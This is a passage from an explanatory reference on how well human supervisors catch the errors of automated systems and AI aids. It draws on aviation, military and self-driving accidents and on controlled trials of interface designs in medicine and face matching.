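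In their 2012 final report, France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the pilot's control inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that the crew never identified the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They also criticised the information the crew received. No display clearly showed that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The stall warning was programmed to switch off when the measured speed was too low to be valid, so it stopped during the deepest part of the stall and came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

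If the pilots had held a normal nose angle and engine power, as the procedure for unreliable speed required, the aircraft would probably have stayed in the air until the speed readings returned, which happened within about a minute. Kahn and colleagues also report a concern that pilots had lost skill because they so seldom flew by hand with Airbus automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

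Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed less than five months apart and killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times during a flight of about 12 minutes.

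Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. In an early simulator test described in a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds, and Boeing rated the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS activated by mistake, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots who died had to deal with MCAS, a shaking control column, and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time.

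These pilots had several minutes, far longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed, but they spent them working out which of many warnings mattered. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Uber in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot

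On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

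Uber's safety driver had been looking at a phone for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months earlier.

Members of the public who use Tesla's Autopilot have the same kind of supervisory job, because it is a Level 2 system and the driver has to keep watching. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. According to the NTSB, the car had detected the driver's hands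 on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had tested the system shortly before the crash and written that he was so comfortable with it that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls.

In 2024 NHTSA finished reviewing 956 crashes that reportedly involved Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The regulator concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

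### With nobody there, or with a better design

The table gives a judgement on each case. These are estimates, since nobody can rerun an accident.

| Accident | With no supervisor | With a better design |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Unclear: depends on the firing rule | Showing altitude on the main screen might have prevented it |
| Tornado | Same result in automatic mode | Narrower missile criteria would probably have prevented it |
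| F/A-18 | Same result with launchers ready | Separating "ready" from "fire" would have given the officer another chance |
| Air France 447 | Probably survivable if the aircraft had held a steady nose angle and power | Clearer speed and stall warnings might have prevented it |
| 737 MAX | Would have crashed sooner | Comparing two sensors would almost certainly have prevented both |
| Uber in Tempe | Same result | Automatic braking would probably have prevented it |
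| Tesla Autopilot | Many more crashes | Closer checks on attention would probably have prevented some |

The people in charge turned a sound or recoverable situation into a disaster only in the *Vincennes* and Air France cases, and this is uncertain for the *Vincennes*. Such accidents add to S, the right answers a supervisor spoils, in the formula from the start of this reference. In the other cases the machine erred first and the person failed to correct it. Those accidents keep C low, but they are no reason to expect the same machine to do better alone.

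Even when supervisors don't make anything worse themselves, their presence can still do harm because designers may rely on them. Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and told investigators that it relied on the driver to intervene. Boeing expected pilots to correct an MCAS failure, so it rated such a failure as less dangerous and accepted a system that depended on one sensor. Hawley writes that Patriot's developers knew the software misclassified aircraft and assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could.

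Suppose a manufacturer wants no more than one disaster in a million flights. If it believes that crews will correct 99% of failures, it can accept a system that fails on 100 flights in a million. If crews actually correct 60%, 40 flights in a million end in disaster. The crews prevent most of the crashes, but passengers would have been safer if the manufacturer had expected no help from them, because it would then have had to build a system that failed only once in a million flights.

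### Army and Navy, Airbus and Boeing

If design and training determine whether supervision works, organisations that use similar machines differently should get different results. Kahn and colleagues make two comparisons between such organisations.

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer almost the same choices, from identifying each aircraft by hand to firing automatically unless someone stops the engagement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training emphasised drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact and taught them that the equipment could be wrong. Kahn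 and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on the person, and that both approaches carry risks.

The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that accident. The manual contains a warning that identification equipment may malfunction, but also an instruction to assume that a contact is an enemy if it does not reply correctly and time is short. This is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

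The Navy had a similar accident a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the ship's identification system had malfunctioned. A preference for human judgement did not help sailors who lacked this information. The U.S. Navy inquiry also found a lack of integrated training, according to a summary published by Seawaves.

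The two services also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. A Patriot engagement crew was two people in a van, while a cruiser had a room of specialists. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which give a crew less time to respond than most aircraft do. Nobody can say which service had the higher error rate without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked.

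Airbus sets hard limits that normally stop a pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, while Boeing sets soft limits that a determined pilot can exceed. Both companies' aircraft are very safe, and a handful of crashes among millions of flights is too few to show which approach is better. But in all three crashes, the aircraft did not behave as its maker's philosophy would lead pilots to expect. The Air France crew had lost the hard limits, and the MAX crews were trying to counteract software on an aircraft whose maker promised the pilot the final say. This supports Kahn and colleagues' view that consistency matters more than the choice of philosophy.

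### Causes in how the military buys software

Ding looks for the causes of accidents in decisions made years earlier. The American military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

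The development process can cause accidents by producing awkward displays, leaving developers ignorant of how people will use the system, or leaving known faults in place because fixing them would cost too much. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s that Aegis should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The contractor did not add this, so sailors on the *Vincennes* had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers, because the battery's clock lost precision during long use. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

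Ding also discusses the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused about which station controlled the propellers. Ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. It surveyed crews only after the collision and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred the old controls.

Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from its own team, which was accustomed to revising programs with their users. When the software had trouble handling the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

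Ding makes a good case that earlier advice from operators would have exposed some of these faults, but the history is weaker at explaining why particular accidents happened. The waterfall process was standard, so it also produced the Patriot software that stopped nine missiles in 2003 and the Aegis displays on ships that never shot down an airliner. The commander of the *Sides*, a frigate near the *Vincennes*, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, so something about the *Vincennes* crew or the battle they were fighting must also have mattered. The Kabul evacuation lasted 17 days, and a planning tool that fails under load is a milder test than a missile system in combat, as Ding partly acknowledges.

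Ding corrects a bias in official inquiries. The *Vincennes* report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators, who may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. But every complicated system has some design faults, so a researcher who looks for them will also find them.

### Does changing the design work?

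People can blame almost any accident on bad design afterwards. They can call an alarm too quiet if the crew ignored it, or too insistent if the crew obeyed it when it was false. To test such a claim, someone has to change the design and measure what happens.

The 737 MAX comes closest to passing that test. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots. The aircraft returned to service from late 2020, and by the end of 2025 investigators had traced no further crash to MCAS. However, this change mostly made the machine fail less often, so it provides little evidence on whether a better interface makes people better supervisors. The evidence from the Tempe crash has the same limit. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in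 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Attempts to improve drivers' supervision have shown less success. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them software with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could ignore the instructions and opt out of some of the safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, after crashes in cars that already had the update. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the more advanced Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. That investigation also covered how much time drivers had to respond.

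The Army made more changes. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software together with a coordination centre, modelled on an Aegis ship's, to give crews a better picture of the sky. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the test could not show how the new equipment would have performed with properly trained crews. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

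Defenders of the design explanation could reasonably count training as part of the design, but that makes their claim much harder to refute, because any failure with a new display can then count as a failure of training. It also changes the practical advice, because an army that needs far more experienced crews as well as a new display has to consider whether it can keep such crews. Hawley found that routine personnel practices moved Patriot operators on before they became truly proficient.

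### The rescues that nobody records

All these cases come from accident files, which leave out most of the occasions when a supervisor prevented one. Suppose a machine fails dangerously 100 times, supervisors rescue it 95 times, and they cause two accidents of their own when it is working. Investigators will open seven files, and every one will describe a person who failed. Without supervisors there would have been 100 accidents. In general, if the machine fails N times, supervisors correct a share h of the failures and cause M accidents themselves, the files contain

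N × (1 − h) + M

accidents, while supervision prevents N × h − M. A count of accidents alone cannot reveal h. The same seven files could come from a machine that failed only five times, with supervisors who corrected nothing.

The files also omit harm that people do without causing an accident, such as a needless override that delays a flight. Near misses would help fill both gaps, but only if someone records them. For the Air France inquiry, the BEA examined 13 earlier flights in which Airbus aircraft of the same family had lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude, and all of those crews had kept control. Someone who read only about Flight 447 would not know that a crash was an unusual outcome of this failure.

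Lion Air Flight 610 crashed the morning after a different crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the earlier crew switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's report to the engineers mentioned some of the faulty readings but left out the shaking control column and the procedure that had saved the flight.

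## Interfaces and workflows that have been tested

Accident investigators can only estimate whether a different display would have saved an aircraft. But in a clinic or laboratory, researchers can give one group of supervisors the old design and another the new one, then count each group's mistakes. If bad design causes the mistakes, the group with the new design should make fewer.

A design can do better in that comparison and still fail one of the two tests from the invented clinic, which compare it with the person alone and with the aid alone. Most of the changes below also take extra time.

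### Asking the person to judge first

A judge-first procedure hides the aid's answer until the person has recorded their own, so it cannot anchor their judgment. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two related designs in 2021. Their 199 online participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Participants using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the designs less.

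People who rely less on an aid may also reject more of its correct advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from software that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the advice shown beside the photographs. For other pairs, they judged first, saw the advice only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The figures below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of their answers.

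| Per 100 pairs | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors corrected | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Software's right answers spoiled | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Joint accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people answered before seeing the software's advice, they replaced fewer right answers with wrong ones. But they also corrected fewer of the software's errors, because they had already made the same mistake in about a quarter of those cases. Since their answer matched the software's, nothing prompted them to look again.

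Both arrangements clearly beat people working without advice, whose first answers were right about 88% of the time. Late advice also beat the software alone, but only by 0.7 points, or about 23 answers in 3,440, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between early and late advice was not statistically significant either. The procedure added little work, since people had to make a second decision on only about 15% of pairs.

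In another of these experiments, 80 people could ask for the advice. They asked for it on 27% of pairs and did no better overall than when the advice was always shown. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation that points to the evidence can make an aid's advice more worth checking, because checking then takes less effort or is more likely to reveal an error. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 731 participants, who used a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations led participants to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

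An explanation that people cannot check only gives them a reason to accept the advice. It may make them accept both right and wrong advice more often, so that they reject correct advice less often but also correct fewer errors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

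| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

The last two columns cover cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

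Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning did reject wrong advice more often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. The list group followed the first entry in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, perhaps because seeing five diagnoses discouraged them from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the full reasoning.

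Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when prompted to reason step by step. The advantage of the step-by-step format survived a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, compared with 78% without AI. Because this second check removes the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice, neither check establishes how much of the gain came from better advice.

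Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did better than radiologists working alone, but GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. The reasoning also took longer to read, at about 190 words a case compared with about 60 for the single diagnosis.

In a field experiment, written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject, but their decisions were no more accurate than with the recommendations alone. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions. According to an earlier account, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the proposals were for a global health challenge, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others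 saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version of the study, is less favourable to explanations. It reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not. Evaluators who read a rationale rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. Wright attributes this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The panel is an imperfect standard, since nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

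A radiologist can check a described mass against the scan, but an evaluator has little evidence for checking a claim that an untried idea will fail. That may be why the rationales helped so little in the second experiment. Such differences between tasks could also explain why explanations had no average benefit in the 2024 meta-analysis.

### Warning about the case at hand

Supervisors may know that an aid sometimes errs without knowing which answers to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to show physicians which ones to check. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations,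 while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families to get the rating for each case.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the same team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

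Both groups had the same flawed advice, so the result shows that warnings help people who already use such an aid. It does not show whether the warned physicians did better than physicians without AI, or than the AI alone. The trial also combined the benchmark figure, which may have encouraged general caution, with the light, which gave physicians new evidence about each case, in effect a second opinion from three other systems.

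The value of the light depends on whether those systems detect the aid's errors. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the light turns red for eight of those errors and for nine of the 90 right answers. The physician then has 17 cases to check closely, nearly half of which contain an error, while only two of the other 83 do. If the systems tend to miss the same errors as the aid and the light turns red for only four, the physician sees a reassuring green light on the other six. Errors that researchers insert into one model's advice may be easier for other models to detect than errors that all of them tend to make. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a harder test.

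### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed a similar display for alarms in 1988. Their likelihood alarm has several levels, whereas an ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a borderline reading as for an obvious emergency.

In 100,000 readings, the heart monitor described earlier gives 99 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Suppose its designers split the alarm in two. A red alarm catches 80 of the dangerous rhythms and sounds for one harmless reading in 1,000, and an amber alarm replaces the rest of the original alarms.

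| Alarm | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Red | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Amber | 19 | 4,895 | 0.4% |

The monitor detects as many emergencies as before, but the nurse can now run to every red alarm and glance at a screen for the amber ones. However, the nurse may learn to ignore amber alarms and so miss 19 emergencies.

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared the two kinds of alarm in a laboratory while participants did another task. Those with the likelihood alarm trusted it more, responded to more alarms and did better at both tasks. Some participants could also check alarms against the underlying data. Checking improved their responses with either alarm, but with the ordinary one it took attention away from the other task. The experiment compared the alarms only with each other, so it does not show whether people did better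 or worse than the alarm system would have alone.

Adding a similarity score to the software's verdict has helped less. In another face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues gave 77 people the software's verdict on every pair, with the score either always displayed or available on request. Participants asked for the score on only 13% of pairs when it was optional, and always displaying it did not make them more accurate. The paper also summarises three earlier face-matching studies, which found that similarity scores did not stop people from accepting wrong advice.

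The scores may have been hard to use because participants had to work out for themselves how similarity related to the chance of an error. The software declared a match at any similarity above 60%, so a score of 62% meant a borderline match and 95% a clear one. A likelihood alarm, by contrast, gives the chance of danger directly.

### Letting a second person break the tie

All these designs leave one person to decide whether to accept the aid's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose the hybrid confirmation tree, an alternative for yes-or-no questions. For example, a dermatologist and an AI each decide whether a mole is cancerous, without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second dermatologist breaks the tie.

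Under this rule, people overrule the AI only when two of them disagree with it. Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all three make unrelated errors, the tree corrects an AI error in (1 − a) × p² of cases and spoils a right answer in a × (1 − p)². It beats the AI alone when the first is larger than the second, which means

(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a).

A person who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Squaring this gives 9 to 1, so two such people can improve on any AI that is less than 90% accurate.

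| AI alone | Tree with two people who are each 75% accurate | Cases that need the second person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82.5% | 40% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 35% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 95% | 91.9% | 28% |

The gains will be smaller if the people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. The rule was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that included an explanation.

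The tree did not always beat the AI alone. It narrowed the gap on tasks where people with advice had done worse than the AI, and widened their lead on tasks where they had done better. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, so the website would do much better to accept the AI's verdict.

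The tree outperformed ordinary advice because the two arrangements settled disagreements differently. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree independently chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree agreed with the first 47% of the time.

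The tree is therefore a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors. Compared with ordinary advice, accuracy with the tree was 10.4 points higher on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points lower on cases it got wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree gains about eight right answers per 100 cases and loses about three. If following the AI when it is wrong does more than three times as much harm as overruling it when it is right, ordinary advice is better. That might well be true for an organisation that employs supervisors to stop rare disasters.

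The second person, who broke ties between the first reader and the AI, was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for this role. In the five data sets that allowed the comparison, a weak first reader gained 17 points over ordinary advice when paired with a strong tie-breaker. But Berger and colleagues simulated these pairs from answers people had already given. A real tie-breaker might behave differently if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

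### Dividing the cases

An organisation can save people's time by letting the aid sort the cases. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates how likely each application to its competitions is to pass a first screening, then marks it as a pass, a fail or one for staff to decide. Having people confirm the clear cases might add little, since Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

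The largest tests have been in breast screening. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

The trial had shown that the new system reduced radiologists' reading workload and found more cancers, but some of these cancers might never have harmed the women. Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, and published the result in January 2026. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but a substantial increase with AI is unlikely. Screening with AI had found 80.5% of the cancers known by then, compared with 73.8% for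 standard reading. Both gave false alarms to about 1.5% of healthy women.

The German study, PRAIM, covered about 463,000 women. Its software labelled the scans that looked clearly normal and left uncertain ones unlabelled. If a radiologist was about to pass a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, it prompted them to look again. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did so without calling back more women for further tests. They spent 43% less time on scans labelled normal than on the others.

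Radiologists in PRAIM could overrule the software whether it labelled a scan normal or suspicious. Its prompts to take a second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also called back 1,905 women whose scans it had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. These overrides caused far more errors than they prevented, but they reduced harm overall if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman.

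Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the software, so women were not assigned at random and the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. MASAI assigned women at random, but it changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

Both studies compared AI support with two radiologists, and neither had a group in which the software decided alone. An earlier simulation on past scans by Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked for the company behind the PRAIM software, included that comparison. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but dividing the cases between them was more accurate than either alone. When the software decided the cases where its confidence was highest and the radiologist read the rest, they found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist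 alone, with fewer false alarms. In MASAI and PRAIM a radiologist still looked at every scan, so these studies are better evidence for using an aid to direct people's attention than for removing people from the easy cases.

### Comparing two diagnoses

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built the system described earlier by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. The system compared its own diagnosis with a physician's, and physicians could also discuss the case with it.

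One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then gave the AI their answers along with the case. Both groups scored higher than physicians without AI, but neither outscored the AI alone. The AI scored 87% in the main comparison, slightly below its median of about 90%. Using the 87% figure, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first closed about 83% of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI, and those who answered first closed about 58%.

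Answering before the AI seems to have slowed the physicians without helping them. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physicians answered first and 631 when the AI did. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The group that saw the AI's analysis first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient's care. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research on diagnostic aids, in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards.

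The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, although it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A judge-first procedure can therefore fail to keep the two judgments independent if the AI sees the person's answer. A designer could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

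Everett and colleagues credit the design for the physicians' improvement, because an ordinary chatbot had brought no significant gain on the same cases in the 2024 trial. That is plausible, but the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI. 8% had never used it, compared with about 32% in the earlier trial. The scores for unaided physicians also came from the first answers of the group that judged each case before using the AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. When these physicians revised their answers, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

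### Which changes have held up

Dividing the cases has the best record. In two large studies, conducted in different countries with different software, it increased the number of cancers found without a large increase in false alarms, and it saved radiologists time. The tie-breaking rule worked on ten datasets, but only in a single reanalysis, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well with live cases. The evidence for the traffic light and for the system that compares diagnoses comes mainly from one trial each.

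The results for the older ideas are less consistent. Delaying advice has repeatedly made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but it has not reliably made them more accurate. One format of explanation helped radiologists and another did little, and explanations may have cancelled the benefit of the advice for the proposal evaluators. In the laboratory, likelihood alarms help people divide attention between tasks, but similarity scores have not helped people match faces.

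These tests support the claim that design matters. Radiologists using the same language model followed its wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with one format and 80% with another, a difference that is hard to attribute to the radiologists. But the tests give less support to the idea that a better display will make people good at judging an aid's advice. The tie-breaking rule doesn't require anyone to judge the advice, and breast screening improved when software directed radiologists' attention to particular scans. No live trial here showed a clear gain over an aid that was already better than the person, so design has not yet been shown to overcome Emanuel and colleagues' objection where the aid is much better.

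Interface changes cannot fix some problems with oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The study looked at the quality of the work for the tutors, not its accuracy. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. The researchers then made six changes to the interface, including a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review and a sharing feature that put them in touch with one another. Both of these helped, but the tutors still did not know whether their work mattered. The course staff had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and an interface cannot show the effect of corrections that have not been applied.

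## Reasons for supervision other than accuracy

In an ordinary month, the invented clinic gets 50 fewer correct readings with its physicians than it would from the aid alone, and it also pays their salaries. It might still have good reasons to keep them, because physicians can take responsibility for a diagnosis, listen to a patient who objects to it, consider factors the aid leaves out, and report it if the aid keeps repeating a mistake. Together these benefits have to be worth more than the lost readings and the salaries, and the clinic should ask whether it could get them without having a person check every scan.

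### Someone to answer for the decision

A physician can explain a decision, apologise for it and lose a licence over it, and may therefore check more carefully. But a court can make a hospital or a manufacturer pay for a wrong diagnosis that no physician checked, so accountability does not require a person in every decision. Fear of blame can also distort judgement. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain people just before an election probably chose what they could most easily defend.

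The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a supervisor with only nominal control may end up taking the blame for the machine. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the EDPS quotes her. After an accident, the operator's failure to step in is easier to see than the decisions, made years earlier in an office, that left the operator little chance of doing so. If the operator takes the blame, the company has less reason to change the design.

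After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That driver had some real control over the car. It is harder to justify an organisation holding a supervisor responsible for a whole decision when the supervisor could hardly have changed the outcome. By Douer and Meyer's measure, even an ideal supervisor contributes very little to a decision when the aid is far more sensitive than the supervisor.

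The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, real freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the job. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, failed the last condition. It compared tax records with what benefit recipients had reported and demanded money back when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the demands, but many let them through without a proper check because managers set targets for the number issued.

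A hospital that cannot meet these conditions could make the whole system the responsibility of a senior manager, who would at least have the power to change it.

### Someone who can hear an objection

People who object to a decision may want a person to listen to them even if the decision is right. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research in which people thought humans were easier to persuade than AI and better at considering individual circumstances. The article also warns that this expectation is misplaced if the doctor in charge has no authority to change the AI's decision.

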